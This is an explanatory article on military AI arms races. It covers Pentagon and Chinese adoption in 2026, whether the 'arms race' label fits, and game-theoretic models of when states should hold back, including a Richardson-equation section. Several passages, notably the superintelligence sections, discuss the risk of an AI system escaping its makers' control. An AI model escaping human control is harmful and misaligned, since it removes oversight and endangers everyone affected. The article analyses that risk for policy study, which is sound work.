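# Arms races in military AI: whether restraint slows rivals, and what espionage changes

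## What is the arms race in military AI?

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up or improve weapons at least partly in response to each other. The classic cases are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Since the mid-2010s, officials, researchers and journalists have applied the term to military AI. Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, from software that selects targets or helps with planning to weapons that choose and attack targets themselves. The main rivals are the United States and China. Companies play an unusually large part because private firms build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

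The leader is the side ahead in a technology, and the laggard is the side behind. Analysts usually state the capability gap between them in months or years. Unilateral restraint means giving up, limiting or delaying a capability without a binding promise that the rival will do the same.

Two countries that both want peace may still arm, because the steps one takes to make itself safer make the other less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Suppose a country that fears a surprise attack buys software that searches satellite images for its neighbour's mobile missile launchers. It intends to use the software only if the neighbour strikes first. The neighbour can't be sure of that, but it knows its launchers have become easier to find, so it builds more of them, adds decoys and buys similar software. Both countries have spent money, and the first faces more missiles than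 before. In *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Nimra Javed expects AI targeting to have roughly this effect, and expects states with small nuclear arsenals to feel it most.

In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, the Peking University scholar Qi Haotian (2026) considers the American-Chinese case worse than a plain security dilemma, because each country wants to protect what it has and also hopes that AI will shift the balance in its favour. If Qi is right, reassurance alone will not end the competition, since it can ease each country's fear of the other but does little to reduce their ambitions.

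### The competition in late 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, and ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy sets out seven "pace-setting projects". One is meant to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, another to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and a third to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models. The newest models must reach users within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that are not in statute, and Hegseth listed policies on testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", and the Pentagon later broke with the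 AI company Anthropic over this demand.

Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. The public text includes no estimate of either risk to support this comparison.

Haste can compromise the safety of military technology even without an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure from a funding deadline rather than a rival, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

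Two months after the memorandum, with the United States at war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI systems were helping his staff to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". Javed describes the main one, the Maven Smart System, as combining radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture. Staff used it to identify targets, generate courses of action, assess damage from strikes and draw up new target lists. The White House counted 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. This was a very fast campaign, but the software's contribution cannot be isolated from the count because the supply of aircraft and munitions also affects the pace. Javed argues that quicker target lists will push states to stockpile more missiles and drones. She cites the US Navy's request for a 1,200 per cent increase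 in Tomahawk missile production, but concedes that there is no evidence that AI caused it. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed an agreement with seven AI companies to run their systems on classified networks.

As of 2026, the public record on how fast China's military is adopting AI is much thinner than the record on the Pentagon. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the People's Liberation Army, Qi writes, and wants the army basically modernised by 2035 and "world-class" by mid-century. The best-known public estimate of Chinese military spending on AI is more than $1.6 billion a year, published in October 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The centre also found that most of the army's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010 rather than older state-owned arms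 makers. The spending estimate is five years old and predates the present generation of AI models.

Most of what outsiders know about autonomous weapons in a large war comes from Ukraine. Some drones there can finish an attack alone, but most of the fighting still depends on human pilots. The law professors Arbel and Tokson write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that both Russia and Ukraine deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that people still steered most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front by remote control, and that the drones did not really cooperate with one another.

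Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat smaller wars as testing grounds that speed up military AI competition among the great powers. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn from such wars. In the United States, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs the Pentagon's main drone programme, also drew on recent wars when he justified his budget in September 2026. He pointed to Ukraine and the Middle East, where a $100,000 drone can attack a $2 billion ship.

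### The dispute over the label

Whether any of this amounts to an arms race depends on the definition. Scharre used one from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormal and simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities, and the growth must come from their rivalry rather than domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Scharre granted that the United States and China might meet Wallace's criteria for comparability and rivalry, but concluded that their spending did not qualify. An independent estimate for 2020 put AI research and development at $5 billion, or about 0.7 per cent of a US defence budget of over $700 billion.

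His other objection was that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon, and that most investment in it has civilian ends. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that most scholars accept this for AI as a whole, but also accept that a wider technology race could contain an arms race in AI's military applications. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, has published a version of the objection which holds that profit drives the competition and that the leading companies are not building weapons. This argument is weaker now that seven of those companies have agreed to serve classified military networks, though supplying a model to an army is still some way from building weapons.

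Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" instead. A race has a finish line, and they see none here short of conquering or permanently disabling the competitor. They add that calling the competition a race can create one, because each government sees the other's talk of racing, and the spending that follows, as a threat. The Pentagon's January strategy, however, uses the phrase "AI arms race".

The sums have changed since 2021, at least in budget requests. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, DAWG, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The Pentagon's total request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent above the current budget. Taken at face value, growth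 of that order would be several times Wallace's threshold.

Part of the jump is old spending under a new heading, because the request "consolidates" all work on unmanned systems, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose. A fairer comparison is the total for drones and counter-drone technology, which ExecutiveGov put at more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level. Even this overstates the yearly growth. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon planned to spread $53.6 billion of the DAWG money over five years (*Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*). If it did so evenly, the total would grow by about a quarter in the first year instead of tripling.

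The same $53.6 billion also depended on reconciliation, which lets a united majority party pass a budget bill on party-line votes. By September the bill looked unlikely to pass. Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026) reported that without it DAWG would keep about $1 billion, four times its previous budget but less than 2 per cent of the plan. On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and that the final defence total would probably be closer to $1 trillion, as Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026).

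If $1.5 trillion was 42 per cent above the current budget, that budget is about $1.06 trillion, and a final figure near $1 trillion would mean little or no growth. The comparison depends on how one-off reconciliation money in the current year is counted. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee described its proposal of $1.07 trillion as the largest annual discretionary sum for defence in American history after inflation, and noted that it was 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

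So on Wallace's test, the United States had still not entered an arms race by December 2026, and China's public figures are too poor to run the test. Scharre held to his view in October 2025, when he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget and spoke of an "adoption competition". But Wallace's test measures spending, and software can change what an army does at little cost. On the broader definition, in which rivals improve weapons partly in response to each other, the label fits the military uses of AI better than it did in 2021, because commanders have used AI targeting in a major war and officials on both sides cite the other as the reason to hurry. Those officials' statements don't show whether the two sides would have bought the same systems anyway.

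### Three things a state can hold back on

Calls for restraint in military AI often run together decisions that different people make and that leave different kinds of evidence.

A state can hold back on building frontier models. Companies make most of the decisions about building them, under whatever rules their governments set. Holding back slows progress in weapons, but the main losses are civilian, in productivity, medicine and science. The evidence is comparatively good, because companies release many of their models and outsiders can test them. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later.

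In most changes of tactics, Scharre told Rodriguez, having a technology first matters less than working out how to use it, as with the tank and the aeroplane. An army that does not adopt AI models misses practice in using them, and it cannot make that up by downloading a better model. Budgets, contracts and strategies give outsiders only a partial view of adoption. Marks would not describe the programmes he was asking Congress to fund, because all of them are classified.

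American policy does not forbid weapons that act without human approval, though many people assume it does. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain systems before development and again before fielding. American officers often say that a human should stay "in the loop", but Scharre points out that this is not official policy. China's stated position is that military AI should remain under human control, but this does not ban any particular weapon either. Warships have carried air defences with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles leave people too little time to react.

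Speed makes restraint on autonomy hard to sustain. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made worse decisions than people but made them faster. Stock exchanges faced a similar problem with high-speed trading, and regulators responded with automatic halts when prices move too quickly, but no regulator has authority over two rival armies. Evidence is also scarcest for autonomy, because a drone that waits for permission may look the same from outside as one that does not.

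A government can restrain itself in one of these areas and race in the others. It might build and adopt AI as fast as it can and still insist that a person approve each attack. If a rival ignored one kind of restraint, that is only weak evidence of how it would respond to another.

### Two claims about restraint and spying

Opponents of restraint argue that rivals will go ahead anyway, so holding back only hands them the lead. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses AI development over safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China). Qi, who views the race from Beijing, gives different advice but makes a similar forecast, writing that neither side is willing or likely to make concessions on its own initiative. The argument against restraint assumes both that the rival would not slow down and that the lead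 it gained would matter, and either assumption could be false even if the other is true.

A second claim is that espionage makes any lead short-lived. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI models in the networked data centres of private companies are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in government facilities, so faster American progress brings faster Chinese progress, and vice versa. The philosopher Toby Ord drew a similar lesson from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to Hatz's summary, Ord expects that even under such wartime secrecy, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

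People who worry about China often believe both that its spies can quickly steal advances in AI and that a pause would sacrifice a lasting lead. These beliefs are in tension. If spies can erase a lead within months, a country that holds back gives up an advantage it could not have kept, and its rival may also slow down because it has less to steal. A country loses much more by pausing if its lead would last for years, but a lead can last that long only if the spies are failing.

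## When does holding back make sense for a state?

Whether a state should hold back depends on what its rival is likely to do and how the state ranks the possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps separate these two questions. In the simplest version, two states each choose once between racing and holding back, without seeing the other's choice. Each state gives every outcome a single score that reflects everything it cares about, including safety, money and prestige.

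### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The table gives one state's scores in two different games. The rival's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| The state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The state holds back alone | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing earns it 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Promises do not help, since even a state that fully trusted its rival to hold back would do better by racing. People who say that rivals will go ahead anyway usually have something like this game in mind.

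The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one can leave to catch a hare. Here the state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, perhaps because it considers the weapon dangerous to its owner, and it wants to do whatever its rival does. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back earns 4p on average and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race (2.6 against 2.4), and its rival may too, although both would prefer that neither raced.

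The worse a state fares if it holds back alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back too. If its score for holding back alone falls from 0 to −4, the probability it needs rises from 2/3 to 6/7. A country that expects to lose a war if it falls behind therefore has to be surer of its rival's restraint than one that expects to lose some exports.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma as both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma in 1978. The right policy depends heavily on which game a state is in. In a stag hunt, inspections or a costly signal (an act that a state with other intentions would not take) can be enough, because they raise p, the probability that the rival will hold back. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, information doesn't change a state's best choice, so restraint requires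 a change in the payoffs.

Some rivalries fit neither game. Qi thinks the United States and China each hope AI will shift the balance in their favour. If both expect to come out ahead, each may prefer that both race rather than that both hold back. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and no treaty can resolve it because neither side wants one.

### Cheating that stays hidden

States usually face the choice between racing and holding back more than once, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states agree to hold back, cheating stays hidden for L rounds, and each state will race for ever once it catches the other racing. T is the score from racing alone, R the score from mutual restraint and P the score from mutual racing. The weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one is d. If a round is a year and d is 0.9, a point next year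 is worth 90 per cent of a point now.

A state that keeps the agreement earns R in every round. A cheat earns T for L rounds and P in every round after that. Once the later rounds have been discounted, the cheat's earnings are worth the same as a steady T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L per round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if R is no smaller than this, which rearranges to:

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

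With the scores in the table (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2), the right-hand side is 1/2. A state with d = 0.9 will keep the agreement even if its cheating would stay hidden for six years, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53. At seven years the figure drops to 0.48, and the state does better by cheating. If the score for racing alone rises from 4 to 10, the right-hand side becomes 7/8, and the same state keeps the agreement only if its rival would catch it within a year.

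As the prize grows further, the right-hand side approaches 1, and no realistic amount of patience is enough. Restraint is even harder to sustain if the winner can disarm the loser, because there is then no later round in which the loser could punish it, and the game is back to a single choice. Slow detection lowers the left-hand side, since every extra hidden round multiplies it by d again. Restraint can therefore hold despite poor inspection if the prize is modest, but a large prize requires inspection that is nearly immediate.

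The condition describes only the temptation to cheat, so it leaves out the score for holding back alone. A state that is cheated earns that score for as long as the cheating stays hidden, and this risk may lead it to refuse an agreement that it would itself have kept. Patience and quick detection make restraint possible but do not guarantee it, because racing forever is also a stable outcome of the repeated game.

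### Superintelligence as a problem of trust

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build it would be a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. The argument starts from two beliefs that advocates of racing hold. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

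If both beliefs are true, a state that races puts itself in danger. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. And the few people in charge of it would have the same power over their own country's courts, parliament and army. If these dangers are large enough, a state that was sure its rival was holding back would not want to race alone.

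Katzke and Futerman give illustrative scores to four outcomes for a state. If the scores are read in the order that fits their argument, they are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those scores, restraint is justified if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back too. They conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

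In an example from the same paper, a state needs to trust its rival much more. In this example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that such a state would go ahead. On these figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out war and tyranny at home. If they were included, the state would not need to be as sure. But nobody has measured those dangers, so calling the race a stag hunt is not enough to determine whether a state needs to be 11 per cent sure of its rival or 90.

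The case for restraint also depends on whether China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find no clear public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear race, and they note that the United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Like Arbel and Tokson, they warn that talk of a race could create one. There is some evidence that China is racing, since Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but that is a company's plan rather than a government's. If Rendall and colleagues are right, China is more likely to match American restraint than much of the debate in Washington assumes.

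Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. In their view, governments value relative capability above absolute safety because defeat by a rival seems more immediate than losing control of AI. They score a state's security by subtracting the rival's capability from its own, after multiplying the rival's by a "rivalry coefficient". By this measure, safety work that slows a state down lowers its score whatever the rival does, so both states cut safety to the minimum.

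This result follows because the formula omits the harm from a catastrophe, so a state would never slow down, even with a rivalry coefficient of zero. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the coefficient is above 1, meaning that a state dislikes its rival's gain more than it values an equal gain of its own. Below 1, both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which makes the game Deadlock.

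The claim about what governments value could still be correct. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". The central question is therefore how a state weighs defeat against catastrophe, which a more recent model expresses as a number.

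### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest alone would lead a state to pause work on superintelligence. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition, but their formulas are open to anyone to check. The model has four variables:

- The capability gap between the two states.
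- The winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty. The more of it there is, the less a lead or extra speed decides who gets there first.

Each state either races or pauses. A pausing state keeps competing, but slowly enough to run no risk of catastrophe, and it may still finish first. A racing state is faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, and then both states suffer the full damage.

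In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states with low uncertainty (0.1 on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use), each state has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win if both pause, and there is no risk of catastrophe. If one state races while the other pauses, its chance of a safe win rises to about 70 per cent, but it creates a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state whose rival is pausing therefore prefers to pause too once the cost of losing control is above 1.6.

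Holding back is much harder to justify when the rival is already racing. If the state races too, it has a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe win, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If it pauses, its chance of a safe win falls to 18 per cent, but the risk falls only to 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win and may then lose control anyway. The state gives up 24 percentage points of its chance of a safe win to reduce the risk by less than three points. Pausing makes sense only if the state considers a catastrophe more than 8.9 times as far below a safe defeat as a safe win is above it.

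The two thresholds produce three of the model's four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. When the cost is below 1.6, both states race (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt (Trust), and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Subversion, needs a wide capability gap. For example, a leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice pauses even against a racing laggard once the cost is above 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches 3.6, because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of finishing first from 12 to 38 per cent. So between 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses while the laggard races. Above 3.6 both pause, and neither has to trust the other, because the leader would have paused in any case.

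A state with a large lead thus gives up less by holding back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a similar lesson in 2024 when he urged the United States to race ahead so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead that way, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" implies that the winner's advantage is close to 1. If the loser could instead keep 30 per cent of the value of winning, the threshold for pausing against a racing rival would fall from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty has a larger effect, lowering the threshold to 2.2.

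The 15 per cent risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often about 5 per cent. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that bad. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable reading of these estimates, but they are only opinions, and changing the figure changes the thresholds a lot. The table applies the formulas to two equal states, with low uncertainty and a winner that takes everything.

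| Assumed risk from racing | State pauses if the rival pauses | State pauses even if the rival races | The same, with the speed gained by racing held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | above 2.9 | above 5.2 | above 32.1 |
| 15% | above 1.6 | above 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 30% | above 0.6 | above 21.3 | above 3.1 |

In the third column, pausing alone becomes harder to justify as racing becomes more dangerous. This is because a single number in the model sets both the danger of racing and its speed, so a state that accepts twice the risk also gets twice the acceleration. In the last column, where speed stays at its original level, pausing alone becomes easier to justify as the danger rises. No one knows how much speed a government would gain by accepting more risk, so the model can't be used to determine whether greater danger makes a state more or less willing to pause alone. A more reliable result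 is that mutual restraint is stable if losing control would do enough harm, and that this takes much less harm than restraint against a rival that races.

This is in tension with *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Katzke and Futerman suppose that a state considers subjection to a rival as bad as human extinction. In the winner-take-all version of Roussel's model, that belief sets the penalty for losing control at zero. Racing alone then scores 0.70, mutual restraint 0.50, mutual racing 0.43 and holding back alone 0.18, which is a prisoner's dilemma. For a government that thinks this way, the danger of losing control cannot justify restraint by itself. The case for restraint must depend on the other dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe, above all the risk that a rival attacks before the race is over.

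Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a catastrophe as more harmful than they once did. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polls are of the American public. None of it measures how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat. In the model, two states that know the capability gap also make a single choice about whether to race, and neither can keep racing while spending more on safety.

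### Laggards that gamble and laggards that abstain

In practice states can wait, learn and then decide. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which both sides gain knowledge over time. In each period a state can field the most powerful version of a weapon it knows how to build, field a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Fielding the most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster that would hurt the two of them.

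A simple example shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it fields its half-understood weapon now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 per cent chance of losing anyway. A win scores 0, a disaster −1 and a defeat −e, where e (for enmity) is how much the state minds this particular rival winning. Waiting scores −e. Gambling scores −0.2 − 0.5e on average, which is better whenever e is above 0.4. The state will therefore gamble even if it thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as a defeat (e = 0.5).

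In the full model, a laggard gambles when enmity is high and its cruder technology has a fair chance of working, and waits if either is low. Stafford and colleagues compare Britain, which would hardly cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, with Russia, which might. When the laggard is both hostile and capable, catching up lowers the risk of disaster because it can then reach the same performance with a version it understands better.

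Roussel and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion, since in their model the temptation to race is strongest when the two sides are level. The conclusions differ because a racing state in Roussel's model runs the same 15 per cent risk however much it knows, whereas in the Stafford model knowledge makes a given weapon safer. Theft that closes a capability gap could therefore ease or intensify a race, depending on whether the thief also learns to use the stolen technology safely.

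Safety research can backfire too. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where enmity is fairly low, neither side ever fields its most powerful version if each attempt carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, but both always do if the risk is below 17 per cent. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make the race more dangerous, because both sides would start fielding a weapon they had held back. They apply this to autonomous weapons, where partial improvements could persuade governments to accept a system that still makes serious mistakes. The problem shrinks at higher enmity, because states are already fielding the dangerous version.

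One experiment weakly supports the idea that falling behind leads to recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

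The experiment did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Players took unsafe options as often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players were individuals risking their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how a government would treat a danger shared with its enemy.

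A leader may be able to keep a laggard out of the race by sharing technology. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another preliminary draft, the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research of its own, so the capability gap stays constant. The leader is sure of reaching the final breakthrough first, the laggard gets useful technology without having to develop it, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

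Whether the deal works can depend on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake, and if it is three behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share anything. Offering money sometimes works less well than sharing knowledge, because a laggard that takes the money and does no research falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the money. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

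Stafford and Trager also model a laggard that can do research in secret. The deal then collapses for some parameter values, but it survives when accidents are likely or very harmful, or when the final breakthrough is far off. In those cases the laggard would lose more from secret research than its small chance of winning is worth. The model does not include spying, but a laggard that could steal the leader's discoveries would have less reason to give anything up for them.

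Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts offered no such access. The two superpowers added it after countries without the bomb, several of them able to build one within a decade, objected that the treaty gave them nothing. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed to this, because American and Soviet alliances also protected many of the countries that abstained. Some studies even find that civilian help made recipients more likely to seek the bomb, though one of them also finds that members of the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

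### From superintelligence to autonomous weapons

Most of these models describe a race with a finish line. Stafford and Trager contrast such races with the building of stockpiles, where each addition matters less than the one before. If two navies have a hundred ships each, one more changes little, but a state that has almost built its first nuclear weapon has gained very little until it succeeds. Superintelligence would be like the first nuclear weapon if it gave its owner a sudden and decisive advantage. Autonomous drones are more like ships, because an army that falls behind one year can buy, copy or improvise the next, as both sides have done in Ukraine.

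The repeated game therefore suits autonomous weapons better than it suits superintelligence, because the gain from cheating is usually modest and there are later rounds in which to respond. But cheating is hard to detect, since a drone that needs a person's approval to attack may differ only in its software from one that does not. An army could hide a fully autonomous mode until a war began, which is also when it would gain most from using it. In the inequality, this means that L is long and that T jumps when war begins.

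Katzke and Futerman, and Roussel and colleagues, base their arguments on a catastrophe that battlefield weapons mostly don't risk. A faulty drone may kill civilians or its own side's soldiers, but it does not threaten the survival of both countries, so fear of a shared disaster gives a state little reason not to build it. A state can still have reasons of its own to hold back. Stafford and colleagues mention that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the armed forces rushed in new aircraft. When most of the harm from a rushed weapon falls on the country that fields it, waiting until the weapon works well enough can be the better choice whatever the rival does, so the country does not need to trust its rival.

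Katzke and Futerman do not extend their optimism to military AI in general. They expect arms control to work best when inspectors can tell the forbidden activity from civilian work, and when a country does not use the technology throughout its economy and armed forces. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, because offices and armies use the same models, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the uses apart would also learn military secrets. A superintelligence project would be easier to identify because it would need the largest data centres, though they concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. They suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones and cyberweapons.

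Using AI to advise on or control nuclear launches could cause a shared catastrophe even without superintelligence. If a computer mistook a false alarm for an attack, both sides could be destroyed. Most nuclear states have strong reasons to prefer that no state hands such decisions to computers, which makes this a stag hunt for them. But Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker state that feared losing its arsenal in a first strike might automate its response whatever the others did. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

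## Do rivals' weapons programmes respond to each other?

Restraint by one state can slow a rival only if the rival's effort depends on the other side's. Some dependence seems obvious, since governments constantly cite their enemies when they ask for money. But a state may also arm because its economy is growing, its generals want new equipment or a third country frightens it, and then a cut by its main rival changes little. Social scientists have tried to measure this dependence since the First World War, with limited success.

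### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also did important work on the mathematics of weather, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In his model, x is the quantity of arms that country A holds and y the quantity that country B holds. They change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

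The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. Before 1914, for example, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). The "fatigue" terms a and b measure how much a country's existing military burden slows further growth. The terms g and h are fixed grievances that lead each country to arm even if the other has no arms.

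Suppose both countries have 100 units of arms, time is measured in years and b is 1. Country A cuts its arms to 80 and keeps them there. Country B's arms stop changing when they equal 80l + h. If B reacts strongly (l = 0.8, h = 20), its arms fall to about 90 in the first year and eventually to 84. If B hardly reacts (l = 0.05, h = 95), they fall only to 99.

When both sides react, a change in one side's arms affects the other's, which in turn affects the first. Suppose A becomes less aggrieved, so that g falls by 5, but still adjusts its arms in response to B's. If both reaction terms are 0.8 and a is also 1, A's arms eventually fall by 14 and B's by 11, because each reduction prompts another. If both terms are 0.05, A's arms fall by 5 and B's by 0.25. If the reactions are strong enough that kl is greater than ab, arms levels never settle and can grow exponentially.

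A rival that reacts strongly may still keep building while the other side cuts. Suppose B reacts strongly but starts with only 50 units. If A stays at 100, B at first adds 50 units a year. If A cuts to 80, B at first adds 34. Officials in A would see B building despite their cut and might well conclude that restraint had failed, although it had slowed B's build-up by about a third.

### What the statistical tests found

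Richardson tested his model on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the equations allow, and he counted this as support for the model. But arms industries and armed forces could have produced the same growth by pushing up budgets inside each country, regardless of the enemy. So could two states responding to a third. Smith calls this an identification problem, meaning that quite different explanations predict the same data.

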